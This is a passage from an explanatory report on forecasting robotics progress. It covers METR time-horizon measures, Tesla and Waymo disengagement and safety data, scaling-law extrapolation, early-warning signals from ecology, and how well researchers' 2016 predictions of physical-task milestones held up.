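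However, a list of new terrains can't be converted into years of progress. That conversion would require a measure such as the average distance between falls on the same ground, with at least two results from before the change. The 2009 contest does not help much, because it used a different robot on a different course. Legged locomotion may have made a large jump, but there is too little comparable data to calculate the jump's size.

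The advance also depended on improvements made over a longer period. Researchers had been applying trial-and-error learning to walking for more than two decades. By 2014 they had built electric motors that could control force without high gearing or separate force sensors, and cheaper robots based on similar designs followed. Simulators also became much faster. The advance looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single invention, which would be consistent with Grace's observation that sudden jumps and changes in rate often go together. It would have been hard to see in a graph of any one component.

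Wider use has been slower. As of July 2026, Frey and colleagues describe legged robots that can deliver parcels to front doors and support search-and-rescue demonstrations, but they say widespread adoption still depends on solving major problems. The robots cannot yet take much account of what they are stepping on when they place their feet, and there is no settled way to certify that a learned controller is safe.

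## Can a trend line tell us when robots will cross a threshold?

A trend line needs a measure that stays the same for years, and neither the desert races nor the legged robots provide one. AI systems that work on computers have been measured more consistently. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks their *time horizon*. This is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a person. In July 2025 METR extended the measure from software to several other kinds of work, including driving. If robots' time horizon also doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate when they will cross a threshold by counting the doublings that remain.

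### Measuring ability in human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon has about even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the system will usually finish much sooner.

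A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A robot with the same pattern could be quite useful if its owner knew which tasks it always succeeded at.

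Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months, and in 2024 possibly every four. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares this with results from other benchmarks. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. In one of these tests, more than 75% of the failures its creators examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after a sound plan. Robots that find an object and then fumble the grasp have a similar weakness, so a short horizon may be due to imprecision rather than task length.

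Tesla's driver-assistance system improved the most slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

The study's only manipulation benchmark was RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR took success rates from a public leaderboard and assumed that a person would take as long as the demonstrations supplied with 18 of the tasks. Its discussion of the results gives no time horizon or doubling time for RLBench, so its conclusions about robots come from its data on cars. METR also lists task-by-task RLBench scores among the data it would need to check whether longer tasks are harder.

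### From miles to hours

Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), drives the car while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Tesla does not publish how often people take over, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. METR instead used the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from volunteer owners. According to Fortune (2025), the drivers log problems on the car's screen during the trip, and the most active contributors receive weekly recognition. On the tracker, a takeover, or disengagement, counts as critical if it was needed for safety, for example to avoid an accident or to stop the car from running a red light. A takeover to correct a wrong lane counts as non-critical.

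METR discarded software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2 (about 0.69).

That last step assumes a constant failure rate. Let M be the mean time between failures, and divide a drive of length t into n short, equal parts. The car fails in each part with probability t/(nM), so it completes all of them with probability (1 − t/(nM))ⁿ. This is the same multiplication as for the robot that clears a table. As the parts become shorter, the result approaches:

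success over time t = exp(−t/M)

Setting this to 50% gives a horizon of M·ln 2. For any other success rate s, the horizon is M·ln(1/s).

Fortune reported in July 2025 that the latest version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, 13.2.9, had a critical disengagement roughly every 340 miles. If half of those miles were driven at 30 mph and half at 60 mph, the average speed was 40 mph, so M, the average driving time between critical disengagements, was about 8.5 hours.

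| Required success rate | Horizon as a multiple of M | Horizon if M is 8.5 hours | Times shorter than the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.9 hours | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 54 minutes | 6.6 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 5 minutes | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 31 seconds | about 690 |

The same car had a 50% chance of driving for almost six hours without a critical disengagement, but the chance reached 99.9% only for drives of about half a minute or less.

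The true gap between the 50% and 99.9% horizons may be larger, because failure rates vary from place to place. Suppose a robot does half its jobs in easy buildings, where it fails once every 100 hours, and half in difficult ones, where it fails once an hour. The two rates average to about one failure every two hours. A robot that failed at that rate everywhere would have a 50% horizon of 1.4 hours. This robot's 50% horizon is 3.4 hours, because it nearly always finishes jobs of that length in the easy buildings. Its 99.9% horizon is only 7 seconds, about 1,700 times shorter.

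METR's software results also imply a larger gap. On its curve, the odds of failure typically rise about 1.8-fold each time a task doubles in length. At that rate, the 99.9% horizon is about 2,900 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects such horizons to grow about as fast as the ones it measures.

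### Putting a date on a threshold

Suppose a household robot has a 50% horizon of 5 minutes, and its maker wants it to work for 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. That requires a hundredfold gain, or 6.6 doublings. To raise the success rate over those 500 minutes from 50% to 99.9%, the maker needs another 690-fold gain, or 9.4 more doublings.

| Doubling time | Hundredfold longer horizon | Extra time to go from 50% to 99.9% | Total |
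|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (METR's figure for Tesla) | 11 years | 16 years | 27 years |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to 2025) | 4 years | 5.5 years | 9 years |
| 4 months (software, possibly, in 2024) | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |

The extra reliability takes longer to achieve than the hundredfold gain in task length. For a 99.9% chance of working 500 minutes without a failure, the robot would need to average about 8,300 hours between failures, which is nearly a year of non-stop work. A maker could shorten the wait considerably by choosing jobs in which a failure does little harm and a 90% chance of success is enough.

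The choice of doubling time matters even more, and METR's study doesn't show which row applies to a household robot. METR suggests that abilities with horizons of seconds to minutes may reach days to weeks within five years. Going from one minute to a 40-hour week in that time would require a doubling roughly every five months. At the rate METR found for Tesla, the same increase would take almost 19 years.

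### How well did the driving trend predict 2026?

The tracker has since collected enough data to test METR's trend. Roth's 2026 blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* gives 395 miles per critical disengagement for Tesla's version 13.2.9, released in May 2025. By June 2026, the figure for version 14 was 1,950 miles. A doubling every 20 months would have produced about 620 miles.

The doubling time over those 13 months was therefore less than six months, as short as in much of METR's software and reasoning data. AI Impacts' formula puts the result nearly three years ahead of the trend, which is far short of the ten-year mark but a serious error for anyone planning around the trend. The comparison is inexact because METR's figures gave cities and highways equal weight, but miles per critical disengagement in cities alone also rose about fourfold between versions 13.2 and 14.3.

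Even with the new data, the date of a future threshold depends heavily on the fit. Roth estimates that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, removed its safety drivers when its cars averaged the equivalent of 48,000 miles between disengagements. Tesla would need 4.6 more doublings to match that. It would get there in early 2034 at METR's rate, or in the summer of 2028 at the rate of the past year. Roth himself estimates about 2031, but his fit places Tesla's version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, almost a year before its release, which makes the recent improvement look slower than it was.

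The first figures for a new version have also been unreliable. Electrek (2025) reported that version 13 averaged 723 highway miles between disengagements when the tracker had about 8,000 miles of data, but 624 when it had almost twice as much data. Version 14.1, which Tesla gave only to a small group at first, averaged about 9,300 miles per critical disengagement. The average fell to about 1,640 with version 14.2, which Tesla offered much more widely.

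Roth attributes the fall mostly to the small amount of early data and says the first estimate was very uncertain. But the interval in his chart is narrow, from about 9,140 to 9,390 miles. If that interval is right, chance alone would not explain the fall, and the early group probably had easier roads or drove in an unusual way. At a doubling every 20 months, a forecaster who started from the first estimate would predict a date four years earlier than one who started from the second.

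This kind of selection affects the whole record. Tesla says in *Article 39*, a safety submission for European regulators, that it cannot fully control for weather, traffic or time of day, any of which may influence when drivers turn the system on. If drivers avoid using it on difficult streets, the miles between disengagements will overstate what the car can do. If they begin to trust it on those streets, the figure may rise slowly or even fall while the software improves. Miles per critical disengagement also vary by state in Roth's data, from 2,524 in Texas to 345 in California and 80 in Oregon, so a change in where the volunteers live could create a trend with no change in the software.

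In May 2026, Tesla added an on-screen counter of the distance driven since the last intervention, which could be another source of bias. The app also displays the driver's longest streak, according to TeslaOracle, a news site for Tesla owners. According to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, one owner reported 20,000 miles without taking over, and some people worry that drivers will push the feature too far. A driver who hesitates to take over because it would end a streak raises the measured reliability and may also make the trip more dangerous.

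If critical disengagements happened at a constant average rate of one per 1,950 miles, any one driver would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of going 20,000 miles without one. In a fleet of more than a million cars, a few such streaks could still happen by luck, so this one is very weak evidence about the average car.

No later figures for individual versions are as useful. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion supervised miles in late November 2026, but the counter doesn't separate out miles driven on the new version 15 or show how many trips needed no intervention.

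### Tesla removed the supervisors early

According to Electrek, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, once said that to drive without supervision, the cars should go as far between critical interventions as people drive between collisions. That is about 700,000 miles. The cars were at 395 miles in May 2025, so reaching that standard would take 10.8 doublings, or 18 years at METR's rate. But Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026.

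Tesla ran robotaxis without monitors by restricting the task. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that in September the service operated this way in six cities, only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The robotaxis also use a modified version of the software, and people can drive them remotely when they get stuck. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of federal crash reports, counts 24 driverless incidents in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. A remote operator was driving in three of them.

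These incidents show why the trend predicted the date of unsupervised driving so poorly, though they can't be compared directly with critical interventions and don't show that Tesla met its old standard. The trend covered ordinary owners driving on any road, while Tesla needed to reach a technical threshold only on selected streets at selected hours. Robot makers can limit the task in the same way by starting with one room of a hotel laundry instead of a family home.

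### Waymo's two records

Waymo's longer record shows how a trend can fail in the other direction. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, which the California DMV (2026) describes as incidents where a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern.

Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) shows how much Waymo improved from 2017 to 2018, and Automotive Fleet reports a matching figure for 2018. A Verge article copied by the site techyes covers 2020 and 2021. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog lists the results for 2025, when Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3.3 million miles.

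| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 |
| 2025 | about 19,000 |

Between 2017 and 2020, the distance Waymo's cars drove per disengagement doubled about every 15 months. An analyst who extended that trend would have predicted about 500,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, roughly 26 times the figure Waymo reported. Over the full eight years, the doubling time was four and a half years.

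Waymo's cars may have improved more than their disengagement record suggests. The company blamed the drop in 2021 on the introduction of a new vehicle. Each company also decides what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report notes, so its standard can change. The 2025 figure covers only a small part of Waymo's driving. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 150 million miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area with no human driver. Test cars probably spend more of their time on whatever the company has not yet mastered, so their record may stay flat while the passenger service improves.

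Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities by June 2026, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The company chose the benchmark, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study covers only about 50 million miles, and ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo did 4% worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison sets Waymo's new, well-equipped cars against an average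 fleet that includes old ones, so part of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking.

Waymo's safety record shows almost no upward trend. In June 2025, Understanding AI reported that Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 96 million miles. Waymo put the reduction at 82% after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure after 220 million. These figures cover all the miles driven so far, so they would change slowly even if the newest cars were much better. But the total distance almost tripled in the year to June 2026, while safety relative to human drivers stayed about the same. Once Waymo's cars were safe enough to use, a trend in their safety could not predict how quickly their use would grow.

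The two companies' records also show that the horizon depends heavily on how failure is defined. If only crashes count, and not a car that stops and blocks a street, the IIHS rate implies that Waymo's cars drive about 780,000 miles between failures. At 30 mph, that is a 50% horizon of two years of non-stop driving and a 99.9% horizon of 26 hours.

Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Teslas have one major collision per 6 million supervised miles. That is about 3,000 times the distance between critical disengagements. The human supervisor accounts for some of the difference, and many disengagements would not have led to a crash anyway. A forecaster who confused the two measures would be wrong by more than 11 doublings, or 19 years at METR's doubling rate.

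### Are longer tasks harder for robots?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR tested this and excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length. Questions about videos were one exception to the usual pattern. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of them correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67% when it was 30 to 60 minutes long. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which is not a sensible estimate of how long the model can work.

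METR suspects that length makes a task harder when it adds steps that can go wrong, and a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Ranking robot tasks by how long they take a person would also put many of them in the wrong order of difficulty. Carrying a box down a longer corridor takes more time but is only slightly harder, while putting a key in a lock takes a person seconds but is very hard for a robot.

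Time horizons are also hard to interpret for repetitive tasks. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a person could easily split the work. By that rule, the robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours was doing a very short task many times. Much of an hour's driving is also a series of short manoeuvres, so Tesla's horizon is closer to a measure of endurance than of the ability to complete a long project. Mean time between failures is a simpler measure for driving and folding, and METR accepts it as valid for cars.

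Chores with many different steps might need a horizon measured in actions. In the LADDER test, the best models' results implied a success rate of 87% to 90% per action. If failures are independent, the 50% horizon is about five to seven actions, and the horizon at 99.9% reliability is less than one action. By repeating the same test every few months, forecasters could estimate a doubling time for manipulation without assuming how long a person would take.

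### When the trend itself changes

METR fits an exponential curve to its software data because a straight line and a faster-than-exponential curve fit worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because it is very hard to predict from the early part of such a curve where it will level off. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they can't establish how long that growth will continue.

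A change of method can also mean that what looks like one data series is really two. In January 2025, after Elon Musk praised the tracker's data as a sign of exponential improvement, Fortune (2025) pointed out that some of the older software versions in the comparison still used hand-written rules on highways. When observers counted only versions released after Tesla switched to a neural network for highway driving, progress on highways looked much closer to a straight line. In city driving, the distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40.

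The errors in the two driving forecasts give some idea of how wide a range to allow. Tesla's result was about three times higher than the trend after one year, and Waymo's was 26 times lower after five years. Two cases are too few for a reliable margin of error, and problems with the data caused part of each miss. Still, a forecaster who extends a robot trend for five years should probably allow for an error of several doublings either way, unless small experiments or early warnings can show that the rate is changing.

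The calculation is often more useful in reverse, to find how fast progress would have to be for a claim to come true. If the company with the household robot in the example promised 500 minutes of work at 99.9% reliability within five years, keeping that promise would take 16 doublings in 60 months, or one every 3.7 months. That is slightly faster than the rate software may have reached in 2024 and more than five times the rate METR found for Tesla.

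## Can small experiments or warning signs reveal a jump before it comes?

A trend in past performance can't show a jump until some robot has made it. Developers can look for earlier evidence by training small, cheap models and extrapolating from the results, or by giving a weak model extra help to predict what a stronger one will do. Ecologists look for warnings of sudden change in how a lake or fishery fluctuates. A forecaster can also study what a task requires rather than what robots do now.

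### Curves that change slope

An ordinary scaling law has a single exponent, so it cannot describe a skill that improves slowly up to some amount of data and quickly after that. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the exponent can change. With one change, or break, it is:

L = E + A·C^(−a) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The first part is the ordinary power law, with E the error that scaling cannot remove. The break comes when C, the amount of data or computing, reaches d. Well before the break, the last bracket is almost exactly 1 and the exponent is a, and well after it the exponent is a + c. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a small f means a sharp break.

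Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to small-scale results, then checked their forecasts against larger-scale results. Their formula gave the best forecast on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runners-up. They report accurate forecasts for robotics data too, and the formula came second of four in the RoboJEPA test. These forecasts are much better evidence than a close fit, because with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve.

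The weakness is that a sharp break barely affects the results that come before it. The table shows how far the error above E falls below the old power law if the exponent rises by 0.5 at the break.

| Data so far, compared with the amount at the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | almost zero |
| Half | 18% | 0.005% |
| The same | 29% | 3% |
| Twice | 42% | 29% |
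| Ten times | 70% | 68% |

A developer with half the necessary data could notice the gradual break. The sharp break would have changed the error by about one part in 20,000, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between training runs.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The networks began to improve much faster once they had about 415 training examples. To forecast the rest of the curve, the researchers needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break, even after averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each size. With simulated results that contained no noise, they still needed data from sets of about 415 examples. They could use the formula to predict how the jump would continue, but not that it was coming. They also could not have used it to predict a second sharp break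 further along.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws give only a single best guess. A range would be more useful, although it would still be too narrow if the forecaster assumed the curve had no breaks ahead.

Robot developers face the same problem when a skill appears only in larger models. Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Prediction error, however, fell smoothly across all these sizes. With an earlier version of the encoder, the network that compresses the camera images, the models did not improve predictably as they grew. A forecast from small models therefore depends on the developer keeping the same method, which robotics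 companies rarely do for long.

### Bringing an ability forward

When a model scores no better than chance on a task, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues, including Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine, found a way to produce one for language models. They fine-tuned weak models by giving them extra training on examples of the task. An ability that normally appears only in stronger models then appeared in weaker ones, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker a model could be and still show the ability.

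The method has four steps:

1. Save copies of a small model at intervals during its training, so that some copies are more capable than others.
2. Fine-tune each copy on several different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find how capable a copy has to be before its score starts to rise.
4. Extend the pattern down to the few examples that a user would normally put in a prompt.

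Snell and colleagues measure a model's general capability by its prediction error on ordinary text, which falls as the model improves. They call the pattern in the last step an "emergence law":

prediction error at which the ability appears = k·(log D)^p + q

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, p and q are fitted constants. When D is small, the ability appears only at a lower prediction error, which requires a stronger model.

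The researchers fitted this law to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked its forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, it predicted the right point to within 0.1 units of prediction error. They then removed the more capable copies to see how early they could have forecast successfully.

| Test | Computation needed for the ability, compared with the forecast |
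|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times as much |
| Mathematics word problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

How much warning this gives depends on how quickly developers add computing. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, cites research that found computing for AI models grew three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, the warning would come about 6 to 16 months before the jump. Once an ability has started to improve, forecasts can reach much further. Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold increase in computing, which would take five or six years at the same rate.

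The researchers already knew when the abilities had appeared, and they chose the form of their law partly because it worked best on these four tests. They also made a forecast without knowing the answer, for a hard programming test on which the LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. They predicted the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a larger model on the same data, and developers have since moved on to other data and methods.

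A robot company could try something similar by tracking how much training each new model needs before it can do an unfamiliar chore at all. For example, one model might need 900 demonstrations, its successor 300 and the next 100. If the number keeps falling by two-thirds each generation, a model will need only about one demonstration after four more generations. The company could make this forecast while its robots still failed every time at chores they hadn't been trained to do.

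This will probably work less well for robots. A robot learns the room's layout and the camera's position from demonstrations, as well as the skill, so it may need fewer demonstrations only because the test room resembles its earlier training data. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills, as a robot does when it cleans a kitchen.

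### Warning signs from lakes and fisheries

A lightly fished population recovers quickly from a bad year. Heavier fishing slows its recovery, and beyond a certain point the population collapses. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain that many different systems show this slower recovery, called critical slowing down, near a tipping point, where a small change can push them into a very different state.

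Let y be the population's distance from its normal level, and let r be the fraction of that distance that remains at the next reading:

next y = r·y + new random shock

If r is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone by the next reading. As r approaches 1, disturbances fade more slowly, so each reading becomes more like the last. Disturbances also accumulate, which raises the variance of y. This variance is 1/(1 − r²) times the variance of the shocks, which is 1.3 times when r is 0.5, 5.3 times when it is 0.9 and 50 times when it is 0.99. Slower recovery, more similar successive readings and rising variance are therefore all signs that r is approaching 1.

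In a simulation by Scheffer and colleagues, heavier fishing raised the correlation between successive readings from 0.76 to 0.90 and made the typical fluctuation almost six times as large. Real systems sometimes behave the same way. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Scheffer and colleagues also describe a study of eight abrupt climate changes, in which successive readings became more similar before every one.

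The signs are less reliable when nobody knows what kind of change is coming. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews sudden shifts with no slowing down beforehand, and cases of slowing down that no sudden shift followed. In one model of a prey population, the variance fell as the population approached extinction, whereas the usual warning is a rise. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) associates slowing down with only one of three kinds of tipping, the kind in which gradually changing conditions make the old state unstable. Even a real signal may not be useful, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) concluded about the collapse of honey bee colonies.

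Progress in robotics does not meet the main conditions for this method. The system must keep returning to a normal level, but a record for robot performance has no such level. The system must also approach the threshold gradually, whereas a new training method can arrive all at once. Scheffer and colleagues say that these signs can't be used to detect a shift caused by a fast, permanent change from outside. Benchmark scores may also become more variable simply because more companies are taking part.

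The method also needs long records. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.76 estimated from ten readings would have a typical error of about 0.2, which is larger than the simulation's rise from 0.76 to 0.90. A hundred readings would reduce the error to about 0.07, but robotics has few measures with a hundred comparable results. Even with enough data, the signs show only that a threshold may be getting closer. As Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge, the timing of the transition remains hard to predict.

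In robotics, the best place to look for slowing down would be a feedback loop close to its self-sustaining threshold. Suppose a one-off gain in robot data leads to a further gain r times as large in the next round, and so on. If r is 0.5, the effect halves every round. At 0.8 it takes about three rounds to halve, and at 0.95 more than thirteen. A company could give some robots extra data and measure how long the initial gain kept producing further gains. This would test the loop directly, but each round might take months, and the company would have to separate the effect from everything else it was changing.

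### What a task requires

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters rely too much on what systems do now. He thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. By 2025, these had become some of AI's most prominent abilities.

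His alternative starts from the human brain, because its existence proves that certain resources are enough for the mental tasks people do. He thinks AI developers already have most of those resources.

| Resource | Erdil's estimate of what is sufficient | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation while working | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Yes |
| Computation for learning | 10²⁴ operations, or a billion seconds at that rate | Yes |
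| Data | What a person experiences while growing up and learning | For most tasks |
| Learning algorithm | One that fits in 100 megabytes and takes fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to discover | No |

The limit on the computation needed to discover the missing algorithm comes from how much useful computation evolution could have performed. Erdil puts developers' total computation so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. From the upper figure, reaching the limit of 10⁴⁵ would take fifteen tenfold increases. He assumes each is equally likely to produce the algorithm and expects three by the end of the decade, which gives a chance of 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this in case the reasoning is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

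The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60% before any discount. Because the method spreads the chance evenly over the tenfold increases, it also can't predict which year a jump will come. Erdil gives strong examples of extrapolation failing, but much less evidence that reasoning from requirements has succeeded.

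Erdil wrote that there were no high-quality robotics benchmarks, and that if one existed, a straight line through its scores might put success decades or even centuries away. The recent acceleration in Playground's tests supports his distrust of straight-line forecasts.

But Erdil also expects AI to reach human level first where it has the most data and where people learn least efficiently. He thinks evolution gave people very efficient methods for perception and movement, and much less efficient ones for science. If he is right, manual work should be among the last things AI masters, even if overall progress is fast.

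The data requirement shows how hard the method is to apply to robots. A billion seconds is about 278,000 hours, including sleep. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on more recordings than that, but the model still needed extra robot data for each task. The learning algorithm may be much worse than a person's, as Erdil's argument suggests, or the recordings may lack something people have, such as touch or the chance to try a movement and feel the result. Even a robot that met all four requirements might not reach its economic threshold, because the brain provides no evidence about the price of motors or the durability of robot hands.

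### How long it takes to confirm a change

If none of these methods gives a warning, a forecaster has to detect the jump from the results. Suppose a robot averages 10 hours between failures, and this figure has been doubling every 20 months but suddenly starts doubling every 7. The measurement error has a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5 on a log scale, so a true value of 10 hours will often be measured as anything from about 7 to 15.

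After 13 months, the old trend predicts 16 hours, but the true value is 36, about 2.3 times as high. That is just over two standard deviations (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The gap grows by 1/7 − 1/20, or 0.093, doublings a month, so it takes about 13 months to reach two standard deviations, or 1.17 doublings. Even then, because of random error, a single reading has only about an even chance of being that far above the old trend.

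Monthly readings would help, as long as their errors are independent. The last column assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and knows when the change began.

| Typical error in a reading | Delay with one reading | Delay with monthly readings combined |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.2 | 6 months | 5 months |
| A factor of 1.5 | 13 months | 8 months |
| A factor of 3 | 34 months | 15 months |

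The larger errors are realistic, judging by the early figures for version 14 of Tesla's driving software.

A delay of 13 months could use up most of the available warning. If a robot needed a fourfold improvement to become worth using, it would reach that point in 14 months, only one month after the forecaster could expect a single reading to show the change. Reacting sooner brings false alarms. If 20 independent measures all remain on trend, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will appear at least two standard deviations too high in any round of readings.

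METR's record for software shows a similar delay. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first suggested that the trend had sped up in 2024 from only six data points. Its 2026 update supported the change, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months instead of seven. The post found that another measure, Epoch's index of AI capabilities, had also sped up in early 2024, which made it less likely that the change was an accident of METR's choice of tasks. But commenters noticed that horizons at 80% success looked much closer to a steady trend, and some METR staff reportedly thought noise had inflated the recent estimates at 50%. About two years after the apparent change, people with the same data still disagreed about its size.

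### Signs that should come before wide use

Wide use is a late sign of progress, because a company has to find, test and buy a suitable robot before that robot appears in any count of working robots. The measures below should change earlier. The latest figures come from several companies and robots, so they are starting points for tracking progress and do not show a trend.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Level that would matter |
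|---|---|---|
| Robot data needed per new task | One demonstration for 59% success on short tasks, or five minutes of data for 83% (Generalist, August 2026) | One demonstration or none, at the success rate the job needs |
| Success in unseen homes | 71% at tidying a spice rack and 50% at tidying a dresser (Physical Intelligence, 2025) | More than 90% across ordinary chores |
| Human interventions per hour | None in a 24-hour run of folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | Fewer than six in the hotel laundry, and far fewer in a home |
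| Price | $50,000 to $500,000 for a humanoid (VerWey, 2026) | About $20,000 for a reliable household robot |

The laundry robot saves 5 cents a towel, or $3 an hour, which six interventions an hour at 50 cents each would use up. A 24-hour run without help is encouraging, but by the same rule of thumb for unbroken runs of successes, the robot could still need help as often as once every eight hours. It was also folding napkins, so the result is weak evidence of how often a robot would need help with varied chores.

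The amount of data a robot needs to learn each task will probably change first, since a developer can measure it in the laboratory before selling anything. A fall would matter most for jobs that change often. The price of robots is harder to interpret, because a maker may sell them at a loss to attract customers.

Success in unseen homes is the closest of the four to what a household buyer needs to know. But it is expensive to track, because once a developer has trained a robot on recordings from a test home, the next test needs a new home.

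## How good are people at predicting robot milestones?

None of these indicators gives a date by itself, so someone has to weigh the evidence and pick a year. Researchers, companies and amateur forecasters have long made predictions about robots. Most are too vague to check, but some name both a task and a date.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey covered 32 tasks, and a random subset of respondents was asked about each one. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a task, and others gave the chance that it would be able to by certain years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average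 reached 50%.

Three of the tasks were physical. The dates below count forward from the survey, and the last column is a judgement based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Task | Respondents | Even odds by | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 30 | Early 2022 (5.6 years) | Not clearly |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware | 35 | Late 2024 (8.4 years) | Apparently not |
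| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, using a two-legged robot | 28 | Early 2028 (11.8 years) | Probably, in April 2026 |

The respondents expected robots to reach the laundry milestone first and the race milestone last, but the race is the only one of the three that robots have probably reached so far. The respondents underestimated progress in locomotion and overestimated progress in manipulation.

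The laundry robots in Epoch's February 2026 assessment were still far from matching a store employee's speed on whatever clothes customers leave behind. Building with LEGO seems even harder, since robots received low grades in the same assessment for inserting small objects and assembling furniture.

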